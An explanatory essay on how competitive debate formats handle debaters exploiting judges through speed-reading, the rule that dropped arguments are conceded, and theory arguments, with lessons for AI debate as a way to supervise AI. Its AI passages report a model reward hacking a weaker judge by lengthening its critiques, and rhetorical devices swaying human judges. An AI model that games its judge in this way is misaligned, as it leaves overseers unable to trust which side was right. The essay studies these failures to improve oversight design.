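# How competitive debate formats have tried to stop debaters exploiting judges, and what this suggests for AI debate

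## How a debate is judged and what it means to exploit the judge

Competitive debate is a contest in which two sides argue for and against a stated proposition before a judge, who then names a winner. Schools and universities run it as an educational activity, with leagues and tournaments. Because the judge's vote alone decides a round, debaters practise whatever wins votes. Much of that is what their teachers hope for, such as research and quick answers to objections. But debaters have also learned to speak faster than most people can follow, to make many short arguments in the hope that one goes unanswered, and to turn rounds into disputes about the rules of debating. Leagues have responded by changing formats, judges and rules. The results now matter to some artificial intelligence researchers, who propose to supervise AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge.

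The American format called policy debate illustrates the problem well. In a comment on the 2026 forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former debater who now works on AI debate says that competition has changed policy debate and some other formats so much that outsiders hardly recognise them as debate.

### A policy round from resolution to ballot

In policy debate, two teams of two students argue about a resolution in front of one or more judges. The resolution is a statement that the affirmative team must defend and the negative team must oppose, and it stays the same for a whole school year. For 2026–27, NFHS, the federation of American state high school associations, announced this one: "The United States federal government should establish national health insurance in the United States." The tournament assigns sides before each round, and each team argues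 both sides over the course of the event, whatever its members believe.

The first four speeches are constructives, in which debaters introduce their arguments. The first affirmative speaker typically reads a prepared case that describes a problem with the present system, proposes a plan to fix it, and gives evidence that the plan would work. The evidence is usually quoted passages from published sources, which debaters call cards. A member of the negative team then cross-examines her for three minutes. Some questions only clarify what she meant, but *Judging Debate*, a National Speech & Debate Association guide for new judges, says debaters should use most of them to set up arguments for their coming speeches. The first negative speaker attacks the case and may add a reason the plan would do harm, such as the taxes needed to pay for it. Each side then gives a second constructive.

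The last four speeches are rebuttals, in which debaters only answer and compare arguments already made. The negative now goes first, so it gives two speeches in a row with only a cross-examination between them. In high school debate, the affirmative then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument. In exchange, the affirmative speaks last. It also has the burden of proving its proposition.

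The high school times below come from the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), and the college times from the standing rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026), an American college championship.

| Stage, in order | High school (minutes) | College (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 | 9 + 3 |
| First negative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 | 9 + 3 |
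| Second affirmative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 | 9 + 3 |
| Second negative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 | 9 + 3 |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Preparation time, for each team to use between speeches | 8 | 10 |

With preparation time, that makes 80 minutes in high school and 92 in college.

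The judge stays silent throughout and keeps a flow, which is a set of notes with a column for each speech and a row for each argument. If the affirmative argues that uninsured people put off seeing a doctor and that some of them die of treatable illnesses, the judge writes this in the first column. The negative might reply that emergency rooms treat people without insurance, which the judge writes beside it in the second column. The third column holds the affirmative's answer that an emergency room is little help with a cancer nobody has diagnosed. The judge can then read along the row to see who answered what. An empty cell marks a dropped argument, meaning the other side did not answer it, and many judges treat it as conceded. This gives debaters a reason to spread, or speak very fast, often at 300 words a minute or more, to fit more arguments into a timed speech. Judges usually don't flow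 cross-examination, so a debater who extracts an admission there has to repeat it in a speech to get it onto the flow.

Afterwards the judge fills in a ballot. At the National Debate Tournament, the judge must name either the affirmative or the negative as the sole winner. If the judge has not decided a preliminary round within two hours and 45 minutes of its official start, a coin toss decides it. High school judges also write a reason for their decision and give each speaker points, typically between 20 and 30, which are separate from the result.

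The rules for picking the winner are much looser. NCFCA, a Christian speech and debate league, tells judges in *Choosing a Winner* (2025) that there are several reasonable methods, that debaters may argue for any of them, and that the vote should go to whichever team was "most persuasive to you". The National Debate Tournament's rules make topicality, or whether the affirmative's plan falls within the resolution, a "voting issue", so a judge can decide the round on it. On other questions, debaters rely on the judge paradigm, a judge's stated account of how he or she decides rounds. The college tournament requires its judges to publish one.

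### The blank slate and the critic

The most useful thing debaters hoping to exploit a judge can learn from her paradigm is how she treats an argument she thinks is bad but the other team didn't answer.

A tabula rasa ("blank slate") judge tries to decide only on what the debaters said, setting aside her own knowledge. One reason is that students don't choose their sides, so a team assigned to oppose national health insurance shouldn't lose because the judge favours it. A judge who follows the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a tournament handout, comes close to this. She relies on the opposing team to point out a false argument, and if they leave it unanswered or answer it poorly, she treats it as valid even though she disagrees.

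In the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, high school coach Bryce Piotrowski gives an example from Public Forum, another two-against-two format. The affirmative claims, with no evidence, that large data centres use so much water that they will cause human extinction, and adds that extinction outweighs everything else because it would prevent trillions of future people from being happy. The negative is otherwise winning the debate but never replies to this argument. A judge who takes the blank slate literally has to vote affirmative. The affirmative needs only a few seconds to make the argument, while the negative needs longer to rebut it and has no more speaking time. The claim doesn't need to be likely either, because the harm is so large that a judge who gives it any credit at all may find it outweighs every other argument in the round.

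Piotrowski imagines shortening an argument until only "data centers", an arrow and "extinction" remain. Every reasonable judge would at some point stop accepting it as an argument, so he concludes that every judge intervenes somewhere. He also describes judges who intervene without admitting it, by reading parts of a card that the debater never read aloud or by using their own knowledge of the topic to connect sentence fragments. These judges end up completing the arguments of whichever team explained less. At a major tournament in 2026, he heard a team offer the words "Increased artillery 17-fold" as one step in an argument about war with Russia. This is one coach's testimony, with an example chosen to make his case, and he grants that the quality of evidence in Public Forum has broadly improved. But the incentive he describes would exist even if the worst examples were rare.

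An intervening judge uses her own knowledge or standards to discount such arguments. Piotrowski wants a restrained version of this, in which he would vote only on an argument whose claim, reasoning and importance he can explain back to the debaters without adding reasoning of his own. The data-centre argument fails that test because nobody said how water use leads to extinction. Other judges go further and reject claims they believe are false.

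People don't check every claim equally hard. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Standards* (2025) tells judges to put their opinions aside, but acknowledges that all judges have beliefs and values that affect what persuades them. In *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed having AI systems debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worry about the same weakness, which they call belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. If a negative team knows that a judge is sure government programmes waste money, it can assert waste in one sentence and the judge will fill in the rest of the argument from memory, while the affirmative needs a lot of evidence to overcome the claim. Allowing judges to intervene only when an argument is incomplete reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a missing step is hard to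 notice when one already believes the conclusion.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploiting the judge means using a tactic that raises the chance of winning without helping the judge see which side has the better case. The better case is, roughly, the one that a well-informed judge with plenty of time would find stronger. The tactic need not involve lying or breaking a rule. A team with the better case can also exploit the judge, for example by winning votes with more trivial arguments than its opponents can answer.

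The definition has an awkward result when a sound argument is too technical for the judge. Suppose the negative has a good point about how insurance markets unravel when healthy people leave them, but makes it in the language of an economics seminar. If the judge gives up and votes the other way, nobody has exploited her. The negative failed to explain itself, and NCFCA's *Debate Round Protocols for Judges* makes debaters responsible for putting their arguments in an understandable way. But if she votes negative because it all sounded expert, the jargon won her vote without showing her that the argument was sound. That is exploitation even if every word was true, because a judge who rewards the sound of expertise will reward it just as readily when the economics is wrong. The honest remedy is to break the argument into steps that this judge can check. A high school debater may have only five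 minutes left to do this, but Irving and colleagues imagine AI debaters doing it with a proof thousands of pages long, by narrowing their dispute to one inference simple enough for the human to assess.

Adapting to a judge's known tastes is harder to classify, because leagues encourage it. The National Speech & Debate Association cites Aristotle's advice that speakers should take account of their audience, and a paradigm exists partly so that debaters can. A debater who slows down for an inexperienced judge, or drops the abbreviations, helps that judge see the case. One who replaces her strongest argument with a weaker one that the judge already believes is exploiting the judge under the definition. The two kinds of adapting can look identical to an observer. The association's advice on writing paradigms roughly follows the distinction between them. It invites judges to describe their experience,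 their note-taking and the speed they can follow, and tells them to leave out specific biases about the topic. Yet it also suggests that they describe the arguments they have found most persuasive in past rounds, which is information a debater would want in order to exploit them.

A clear speaker with a weaker case can win without exploiting the judge. Clarity normally wins votes by helping the judge understand the arguments, which may include seeing their flaws. If the opponents fail to point those flaws out, the wrong team may still win. The speaker exploits the judge only when polish alone wins the vote because the judge takes fluency as a sign of being right. Separate speaker points are supposed to prevent this by letting judges reward good speaking without giving that speaker the win. NCFCA reminds judges that a less eloquent speaker can win the round on the arguments and still get fewer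 points. On the same page, it lists clarity, meaning which team was easier to follow, among the things to weigh in choosing the winner. That is reasonable advice, but judges following it could still easily mistake fluency for being right.

### No answer key

Exploitation is therefore easier to define than to count, because nobody can check a judge's decision by looking up whether the United States should establish national health insurance. NCFCA warns that even experienced judges may disagree about who won a close round. The National Speech & Debate Association allows for such disagreement in its scoring. At its national tournament, two judges watch every preliminary round of policy debate, and a team earns ten points for winning both ballots, eight for a split and seven for losing both. Tournaments can therefore measure how often judges agree, but judges who share a taste will agree on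 the same mistakes. Similarly, a league that bans a tactic can count how often debaters still use it, but not how many wrong decisions the ban prevented.

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their judge. Two systems argue before the judge and are rewarded for winning. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. As in debate leagues, debaters may exploit the judge, and the problem is severe because training strengthens any tactic that wins, even if it does not inform the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained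 a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They chose mathematics because the problems have known answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong. In early runs, the critic's output grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the game balanced, but the researchers think that debaters will probably hack the judge by default unless designers restrict them in some such way.

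*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also tested human judges on debates with known answers. Language models wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had one side's speeches rewritten to use one of four devices: anchoring (arranging information so that an early impression sticks), logical fallacies, jargon or length. The correct side used the device in half of the rewritten debates and the wrong side in the other half, which let the researchers separate influence on the judge from correctness. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the true culprit. The devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single device had a statistically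 significant effect on its own. This figure probably overstates the devices' effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and none the other way. The longer speeches, which had the largest estimated effect at 11.1 points, also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge might properly have counted.

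## Speed-reading and the rule that unanswered arguments are conceded

Competitive debaters can't lengthen their speeches as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a timer stops them after eight minutes. Instead, they speak faster to fit in more arguments. This is called spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading", and it helps them win because many judges count an unanswered argument as conceded. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, calls this convention the burden of rejoinder in *Easy Listening* (Sounding Out!, 2012).

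### The arithmetic of dropped arguments

The affirmative is under the most pressure after the negative's two speeches in a row, when it has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument. In *Why So, Negative?*, Richards recalls that when he debated, many affirmative teams could not overcome this block if the negative used it properly. He wrote two debate textbooks in the 1990s and returned to judging high school rounds in the 2008–09 season.

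Suppose the negative needs 30 seconds to make an argument, so it makes 26 in thirteen minutes. The affirmative needs 20 seconds to answer each one, but in five minutes it can answer only 15, which leaves 11 unanswered. If the judge treats all 11 as conceded, the negative needs only one that is important enough to decide the round.

If the affirmative doubles its speed, it needs 10 seconds per answer, so it has time for 30 answers and can cover all 26 arguments. If the negative also doubles its speed, it makes 52 arguments, and the affirmative, which still has time for only 30 answers, drops 22. The table gives the number of dropped arguments in each case.

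| | Affirmative at normal speed | Affirmative at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative at normal speed | 11 | 0 |
| Negative at double speed | 37 | 22 |

Speaking faster helps each team, however fast the other speaks. A faster affirmative drops fewer arguments, and a faster negative causes the affirmative to drop more. Both teams therefore have a reason to speed up, even if all four students would rather talk normally.

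If the negative speaks at *n* times its normal speed and the affirmative at *a* times its own, the affirmative drops 26*n* − 15*a* arguments, or none if that number is negative. To answer everything, the affirmative needs *a* to be at least 26/15 of *n*, or about 73% larger. However fast the affirmative speaks, the negative can therefore make it drop arguments again by speeding up further. When both teams speed up equally, the share of arguments dropped stays at 42%, but the judge now has to understand and write down a new argument every 15 seconds, and then an answer every 10.

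Real debaters have more choices than this. The affirmative can group arguments that depend on the same assumption. If the negative says that the taxes for national health insurance would reduce saving, hiring and investment, the affirmative can reply once that families would stop paying premiums and end up no worse off. It can also choose what to drop, because a short answer sometimes defeats a long argument. Eckstein's example in Sounding Out! is the final of the 2012 National Debate Tournament, on American democracy assistance in the Middle East. In a single speech, the negative argued that the affirmative's plan fell outside the resolution, raised two philosophical objections, offered two alternative plans and attacked the affirmative's case directly. The negative said its alternatives would save President Obama's political capital, which he needed to pass legislation on trade with Russia.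 If the affirmative had ignored this, it would have conceded that its plan led to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. But if it had said that Obama had no political capital left to save, and the negative had missed that one line, the argument would have failed.

The negative has choices as well. In its last speech, it can abandon every argument that the affirmative answered well and spend all its time on one that the affirmative dropped. A weak argument costs the team 30 seconds and nothing more. (Some versions of AI debate try to reverse this by making one exposed flaw enough to lose.)

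The illustration also assumes that the negative saves plenty of material for its thirteen-minute block. Richards complains that negative teams had begun to present all their arguments in their first speech. At the speeds above, the affirmative would then have 16 arguments to answer in its next eight minutes, and time for 24 answers. He thinks these teams were giving up most of the advantage of the block, because the affirmative speaker who had to answer it now knew what to expect.

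### A century of complaints

People objected to fast debaters long before the 1960s, when most accounts of spreading begin. *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020), a post on the debate blog The 3NR, describes a 1918 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Speech Education* by Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. Lindsley made many of the complaints about debaters' delivery that critics still make. Another post on the blog says that debaters with strict time limits have always spoken as fast as their audiences would tolerate. It attributes the trend towards faster speech as much to the strange appeal of fast debate, which it likens to hardcore punk, as to time pressure.

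Nobody knows who first made speed into a strategy, and people seem to date it to shortly before they encountered it. Some credit David Seikel and Mike Miller, a dominant University of Houston team of the late 1960s, but according to Sounding Out!, Miller says the practice was a couple of years older than their success. Glen Frappier, Gonzaga University's director of debate, told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that debaters worked it out in the 1970s. Kent (2017), in *Observations of a Law Student Turned Debate Coach*, says that spreading began in her second year of high school. A 19-year-old former debater whose account appears in *Spreading*, an entry in USC's folklore archive, thinks it is fairly recent.

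Richards gives some reason to take the late 1960s date seriously. He says that affirmative teams in those years began to present their whole case and plan in the first speech, because the judge would assume, at least until the negative's second speech, that the negative accepted whatever it hadn't yet answered. If he is right, debaters were already designing their speeches around dropped arguments when the Houston team was winning.

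Most figures for today's speeds are estimates. Frappier puts college debaters at about 350 words a minute. The former debater in the USC archive says 300 to 400, and the most successful debaters reach 400 according to Sounding Out!. Ben Lerner, a leading high school debater of the 1990s, has a character in his novel *The Topeka School* (2019) read evidence at 340. These numbers are too loose to show a trend, but they give no sign that debaters have become much faster since the 1990s. Debaters may have reached the limit of how fast a person can speak or a judge can follow. English speakers on the telephone average roughly 190 to 215 words a minute. An eight-minute speech holds 2,800 words at 350 words a minute, compared with 1,600 at a conversational 200.

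Debaters introduce each card with a tag, their own one-line summary of what the card proves. They read tags more slowly and in a deeper voice than the quoted passages, so a trained listener can hear when to take notes.

### Whether speed wins rounds

If the arithmetic is right, faster teams should win more often. Researchers tested this in the late 1970s. They predicted that fast delivery, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon would each go with success at tournaments, and that the fastest speakers would use the most evidence and jargon. The results supported none of these predictions.

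That casts doubt on the idea that speed obviously wins, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic. The result in the table depends on how fast a team is compared with its opponents. If every serious team has already sped up, the remaining differences are small and may not predict much. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored, although very short people seldom get into the league. Many debaters may also talk fast without making more arguments, because they give longer explanations or repeat themselves in case the judge missed something. Or debaters may overestimate how much speed helps them, and judges who dislike it may cancel out some of the benefit.

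Other research relied on judges' ratings. Smith-Donaldson (1983), in *An Experimental Study to Assess the Ability of Evidence, Argument, and Delivery*, looked for qualities that separated winners from losers by having judges mark them on scales between opposite adjectives. A separate analysis, of ballots from 42 debates at a Northwestern University tournament in February 1983, found that judges' ratings of analysis, reasoning, evidence, organisation, refutation and delivery distinguished winners from losers over 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. This is a weak result, since a judge who has decided to vote for one team has reason to mark its evidence and reasoning higher, which should make the ratings match the decision more often. The ratings may have missed something that decided some rounds, such as a single dropped argument, or some rounds may have been so close that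 both teams deserved similar marks.

A better test would keep the arguments the same and change only the speed, much as Liu and colleagues kept the facts of their detective stories the same. A second version could keep the speed the same and add weak arguments that the other team leaves unanswered. If the added arguments changed votes and the speed didn't, the problem would be how judges treat unanswered arguments.

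### More arguments, better tested?

Kent opposes spreading but lists its supporters' arguments. They say speed makes room for more complexity and lets debaters raise more ideas, which leads to more analysis. They also say it trains students to take in information quickly, remember it and think on their feet.

The argument about analysis is the most important of these for anyone who wants the better case to win. National health insurance could go wrong in dozens of ways. A team with time for four objections may choose the four that sound best to the judge. With time for twelve, it can also include a dull but serious one about how the plan would pay rural hospitals. Under the concession rule, the affirmative can't ignore that objection and hope the judge forgets it. The rule also stops a judge who likes national health insurance from inventing an answer that the affirmative failed to give.

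In the illustration, when both teams double their speed, the number of answered arguments rises from 15 to 30, so defenders are right that fast debate tests more arguments. But the number of unanswered arguments also rises, from 11 to 22. The negative will look for its winning argument among those 22, so an untested argument can still decide the round.

How debaters use the extra room for arguments also matters. Richards judged tournaments around Seattle nearly every weekend in a season when the resolution was about incentives for alternative energy. Many affirmative teams claimed that their plans would slow global warming. He says he never heard a negative team directly challenge their data on the harm, although he thought such a challenge was easy to research. Negative teams preferred prepared objections that they could use against almost any plan. One affirmative plan called for ocean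 energy "where feasible" and "funding through appropriate means", without saying which technology it would use or who would pay. Richards thinks negative teams used to attack vagueness like that. He saw only one region in one season, and he blames negative strategy more than speed. Still, his account gives little support to the idea that more arguments bring closer attention to the case.

Teams like prepared objections because they can write them once and use them all year, and because any one of them can win the debate if the other side doesn't answer it. That gives debaters a reason to look for the largest harm they can attach to any proposal. The Jesuit magazine America cites claims that a new retirement programme would trigger a nuclear war and that prison overcrowding would destroy the ozone layer. In Sounding Out!, Eckstein describes a related habit he calls a "race to the margins",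 in which a team looks for an obscure argument to defeat a more probable one. An obscure argument is useful, whether or not it is true, because the other team is unlikely to have prepared for it.

Debaters can apparently learn to speak faster. In Lerner's novel *The Topeka School*, they practise with a pen between their teeth to make their mouths work harder. They also read evidence backwards to practise speaking without trying to understand, because understanding slows them down. The book is fiction, but Lerner knew the activity well. Kent objects that such drills take time away from studying the subject of the debate, and reading backwards is a clear example.

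Following fast speech is a more useful skill than producing it. Patrick Speice and Jim Lyle, two coaches quoted in Sounding Out!, say that debaters must understand arguments very quickly and work out which matter most in the round. That ability is useful outside debate too. But learning either skill takes coaching, and the USC entry points out that some schools can't afford a debate programme at all. A team that does compete but has less training may lose to a faster team even when it has the better answer to every argument it reaches.

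### What a trained judge can follow

Supporters of fast debate also say that judges can keep up. According to the USC account, college judges are all former debaters or coaches who have trained themselves to listen at these speeds. Debaters also share the text of their evidence so everyone can read along, and people read faster than they can listen.

Experiments on ordinary listeners give an idea of how much training this requires. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred a speaking rate of 163 words a minute. In another, 100 college students could adjust the speed of a moderately difficult recording, and on average they chose 207. People can follow speech that they find uncomfortably fast, but Eckstein, in Sounding Out!, puts the limit for passive comprehension at about 210, and a debater at 350 is two-thirds faster. A judge can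 plausibly still keep an accurate flow because, unlike the students, she has the text in front of her, listens actively, and by the third round of a tournament has probably heard most of the arguments before.

Judges can keep a flow without checking the arguments on it, however. Kent says that judges catch a few key words while most of the evidence is a blur, so the round becomes a contest over who wrote the better tags. Eckstein says that debaters have too little time to assess the credibility of each piece of evidence, so they assume it is sound and rank it by how much it could help them win. Writing the tag "overburdened courts lead to civil collapse" on the flow takes a few seconds, but the other team may have no time to ask whether the passage underneath supports it.

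The shared text helps here because a judge can read the passage after the round. But she may then complete a team's argument from parts of the card that the debater never read aloud, which is what Piotrowski complained about. The faster the debaters speak, the more the judge depends on reading, and the harder it is to tell whether she is judging their arguments or her own reconstruction of them.

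Critics add that outsiders can't check the result. Even the former debater in the USC archive, who sees educational value in spreading, says that only people inside the activity can understand it. In *The Topeka School*, highly ranked teams who misread their judges lose in the early rounds because spreading sounds like nonsense to people without debate training. Lerner compares spreading to the warnings read at high speed at the end of drug advertisements. Listeners can hardly take them in, but the company can later say it told them. Similarly, a team that drops an argument is treated as agreeing with it, even if it never had time to object.

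Outsiders can't follow an advanced mathematics seminar either, which doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but mathematicians have better ways to catch mistakes. They can interrupt the speaker and go back a line, and others can check the proof for years afterwards. A debate judge has to decide that day, and nobody can look up the right answer later. Most of the judges who could correct her learned to judge by competing under the same conventions, so they may share her mistakes, and the outsiders who might notice can't understand the speeches.

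### The clock and the concession rule

Spreading depends on a time limit, which restricts how many arguments opponents can answer, and on the concession rule, which gives a team credit for each argument left unanswered. A team's gain from spreading is roughly the number of arguments its opponents drop multiplied by the credit the judge gives each one.

A league could try to fix the shortage of time by giving the affirmative a longer speech. At 20 seconds each, answering all 26 arguments would take eight minutes and 40 seconds, so the affirmative would need another three minutes and 40 seconds. But that would be enough only until the negative sped up. If the league abolished time limits, the affirmative could answer everything, but the negative could keep raising objections until the judge was too tired to listen.

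A speed cap would help the judge understand what she hears, but it wouldn't stop a team from winning on an argument whose only merit is that nobody answered it. Even a perfectly enforced cap would return both teams to the top left cell of the table, where the affirmative still drops 11 arguments. Limiting words instead of minutes would have the same result. Nobody would have a reason to talk fast, but the negative would still have more room to make arguments than the affirmative had to answer them. Teams would also have a strong reason to write shorter arguments, such as Piotrowski's arrow from "data centers" to "extinction".

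Changing the concession rule deals with that directly. If judges gave a dropped argument only the weight it deserved on its own, they would still treat an unsupported claim about nuclear war as unsupported when the other side didn't answer it. Some debaters would still talk fast, as the complaints of 1918 suggest, because a timed speech rewards fitting in more good material, but they would gain much less by adding bad arguments.

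Abolishing the rule completely would force the judge to assess every unanswered argument from her own knowledge, and debaters could exploit what she already believed. A team could also ignore its opponents' best point if it suspected that she disliked it. Under a narrower rule, a team that left an argument unanswered would concede only what its opponents had established. This would keep some of the protection against the judge's own beliefs. Piotrowski's test, whether he can explain the argument back to the debaters, is one version of this rule.

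A test like that would also make it easier for the affirmative to keep up. Suppose the negative needed a full minute to explain an argument well enough to pass. It could make 13 arguments in 13 minutes, and the affirmative could answer them all if each answer took no more than 23 seconds. If both teams spoke twice as fast, the negative could make 26 arguments and the affirmative would have half as long for each answer, but it could still answer them all. It would only have to match the negative's increase in speed, whereas before it had to exceed it by 73%. Fuller arguments may need longer answers, so the affirmative might have more trouble keeping up than this example suggests. The negative would still gain from being faster than its opponents, but it could no longer get ahead by making arguments too briefly to explain them.

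Partial credit works poorly for an argument like the data-centre one, whose claimed harm is so large that even partial credit may decide the round. The judge therefore has to be willing to give some dropped arguments no credit.

Leagues have mostly tried to slow debaters down. According to The 3NR, these attempts have largely failed, and even formats founded as slower alternatives have sped up. We would expect this if their judges kept rewarding dropped arguments. The concession rule is harder for a league to change because it is largely a habit among judges. A judge can change it in her own rounds by stating in her paradigm that she won't vote on an argument nobody explained, even if the other team never answered it. But she then has to apply this when it helps a team she disagrees with.

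## Theory arguments and jargon: debating the rules during the round

Debaters can argue during a round for standards other than those the judge announced beforehand. In a theory argument, a debater who thinks her opponent has done something unfair proposes a rule against it, gives reasons why debaters should follow that rule, and asks the judge to vote against him for breaking it. Theory arguments are very common in Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one format, according to *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 1* (2021), an article on the debate coaching site DebateDrills.

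### Who makes the rules

A league's rulebook typically sets speech lengths and citation rules but leaves open many questions about fair tactics. In his essay for the National Debate Coaches Association, Piotrowski points out that nearly all judges will act against a debater who refuses to share evidence, even without an explicit rule requiring it. He also thinks tournaments shouldn't change judges' decisions, even ones that reward poor arguments. If he is right, the judge in each room effectively decides what the rules are, and debaters have good reason to argue about what she should decide. A tabula rasa judge almost has to let them, because otherwise she would be enforcing an idea of fairness that neither debater had mentioned.

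Debaters sometimes ignore leagues' written rules. In an essay in Ritter, Paulsen and colleagues' *The National Journal of Speech & Debate* (2012), James Paulsen, a law professor who debated in the 1970s, describes his first tournament as a Lincoln-Douglas judge. The ballot gave each debater the burden of proving his or her side, which struck him as so odd that he reported it to the organisers as a serious typing error. He later learned that the ballot matched the league's rule, under which neither side starts with an advantage. Yet negative debaters tended to claim that the resolution counted as false until proved, and affirmative debaters tended to let them.

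Debate Hotline's file of ready-made answers for less experienced debaters includes the claim that the National Speech & Debate Association's rules forbid theory, kritiks and rival plans, "but no one adheres". If both debaters and the judge are willing to ignore a rule, nobody else in the room can enforce it.

### A theory argument from start to finish

Theory arguments often concern disclosure, the practice of publishing one's arguments so that opponents can prepare for them. In 2010, Wake Forest University said it would post the full text of its debaters' evidence after every tournament. Other teams were already posting theirs, but Wake Forest was the first to adopt a formal procedure, according to The 3NR's *Full Text Disclosure* (2010). Debaters can now use the website openCaselist to see which cases a rival has read, at which tournaments, against whom and in front of which judge, according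 to Equality in Forensics, which publishes free debate lessons. Coachean's *case disclosure part 2* (2010), a post on a coach's blog, argues that disclosure gives everyone resources that are normally limited to large or well-connected programmes.

Suppose two Lincoln-Douglas debaters are arguing about a resolution from early 2011, that American courts ought to treat juveniles charged with violent felonies as adults. The affirmative has published nothing. After she reads her case, the negative spends one minute of a seven-minute speech on a theory argument. The table shows the argument's four parts, debaters' names for them, and how the affirmative might answer each.

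| Part | Negative's argument | Affirmative's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule ("interpretation") | The affirmative must publish her case at least 30 minutes before the round. | Debaters need to publish only the cases they have already used at a tournament. |
| Violation | Her page on the website is empty. | This case is new, so she had nothing to publish. |
| Reasons for the rule ("standards") | He couldn't research her case, so the judge will hear shallow objections to it. | A large team could set several coaches to work on a new case that one student wrote alone. |
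| Penalty ("voter") | She should lose the round, because nothing less will deter other debaters. | A loss is too harsh, because he could have asked her about the case beforehand. |

The affirmative has only four minutes for this speech and still has to defend her case. A minute on theory takes up a quarter of her speech, compared with a seventh of his. The negative then has six minutes. If she answered the theory argument well, he can abandon it and talk only about juveniles. But if she forgot to answer the part about the penalty, he can spend the whole speech on disclosure, and she'll have three minutes to respond. The judge may then vote negative without deciding anything about juveniles or courts.

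Disclosure gives each side time to think about the other's arguments, which makes the judge more likely to see who has the better case. But it may help strong teams more than weak ones. The student essay *effects of disclosure theory on small schools* accepts that supporters want to make competition fairer but questions whether disclosure does so for smaller schools. Its author discovered openCaselist in December of the first year of high school and faced theory arguments four months later at a state tournament for novices.

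A league can settle much of this dispute before the round by writing the rule itself, so that debaters know in advance what is required. The Washington Urban Debate League's *JV/Varsity Disclosure* requires teams to update their entries by 11:59 pm on the Sunday six days before a tournament.

### Topicality and kritiks

While the complaint about disclosure concerns how the affirmative behaved, topicality uses the same four parts to argue that her case falls outside the resolution. If she defended adult trials only for 17-year-olds charged with murder, the negative could propose a rule that "juveniles" means juveniles in general, and argue that nobody can prepare for every subgroup she might pick. Topicality has a firmer basis than most theory arguments because both debaters had the wording of the resolution in advance. It can also help the judge, who might otherwise credit the affirmative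 with answering a question she avoided.

A kritik attacks the other side's assumptions or conduct instead of its answer to the resolution. The negative might say that the affirmative's description of young offenders as predators encourages the fear that leads to bad sentencing, and that the judge should reject the affirmative's case for that reason even if trying them as adults would reduce crime. University of Georgia's *Judge Choice* has a good reply. It accepts that the way people justify a policy influences how others carry it out, but argues that a judge can support a policy for her own reasons, so bad reasons from the affirmative don't by themselves make it a bad policy.

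A kritik of the way someone debated is very close to a theory argument. Alston and Timmons make this case in *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See*, writing as coaches whose students had wanted to quit Lincoln-Douglas. They report that a judge told a student it was fine for an opponent's moral philosophy to take no position on whether someone could lynch him. They say that debaters already use theory arguments to ask judges to punish unfair or uneducational conduct, and that a student who objects to racism in the round is asking for the same thing with a different idea of what is unfair.

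They are replying to three former debaters, Kristof, Massey and Reiter, who wrote that a judge's job doesn't include improving the world, or debate itself, and that debaters can't oblige her to act as a critical educator just by saying she should. But debaters commonly defend theory by saying that it improves debate. Debate Hotline, for example, tells students to say that a loss "deters future abuse and sets norms". Anyone who accepts that argument can't reject a kritik merely because it asks the judge to improve debate.

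Some of these complaints differ in why a judge might punish the debater. If a debater hides her case, the judge is less likely to hear the best reply to it, so punishing her may help future judges find the better case. Racist language can also keep the judge from hearing the best reply if it drives the opponent out of the activity or makes it harder for him to speak. But a judge may also have good reason to punish it that is unrelated to who was right about the resolution.

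### The better rule or a reasonable debater

Once both debaters have proposed rules, the judge needs a way to choose between them. Under competing interpretations, she asks which rule would be better for debate and votes for the debater who defended it. Under reasonability, she asks whether the accused debater's conduct was acceptable, even if another rule would have been slightly better.

DebateDrills shows what goes wrong with the first test. Suppose everyone agrees that disclosure is good, and the affirmative publishes her case 30 minutes before the round. The negative proposes a rule that requires 31 minutes. She can hardly argue that an extra minute of preparation would harm anyone, so his rule is slightly better and she loses. If she publishes 31 minutes beforehand at the next tournament, her opponent there can propose 32.

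Under competing interpretations, a debater who publishes before the round is vulnerable if her opponent can find any deadline that would be better for debate than the one she met. Under reasonability, the opponent has to show that the other deadline is better by more than some tolerance. An extra minute won't be enough unless that tolerance is tiny.

The process needn't go on for ever with one rule, because at some point an earlier deadline would leave the affirmative too little time to write her case, and *V* would start to fall. But even if she chose the best deadline, her opponent could propose a rule about the file format or how she labelled her evidence. To be safe, she would have to follow the best possible rule on every question he might think of, including ones that nobody had raised before the round.

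Reasonability can also be criticized as subjective and as inviting judges to intervene. DebateDrills' *An Argument for Reasonability Pt. 2* (2021) replies that judges always have to decide whether an answer is good enough, for example when a debater says that a predicted war is unlikely. That seems right, and it also applies to competing interpretations, since the judge has to decide whether the extra minute matters.

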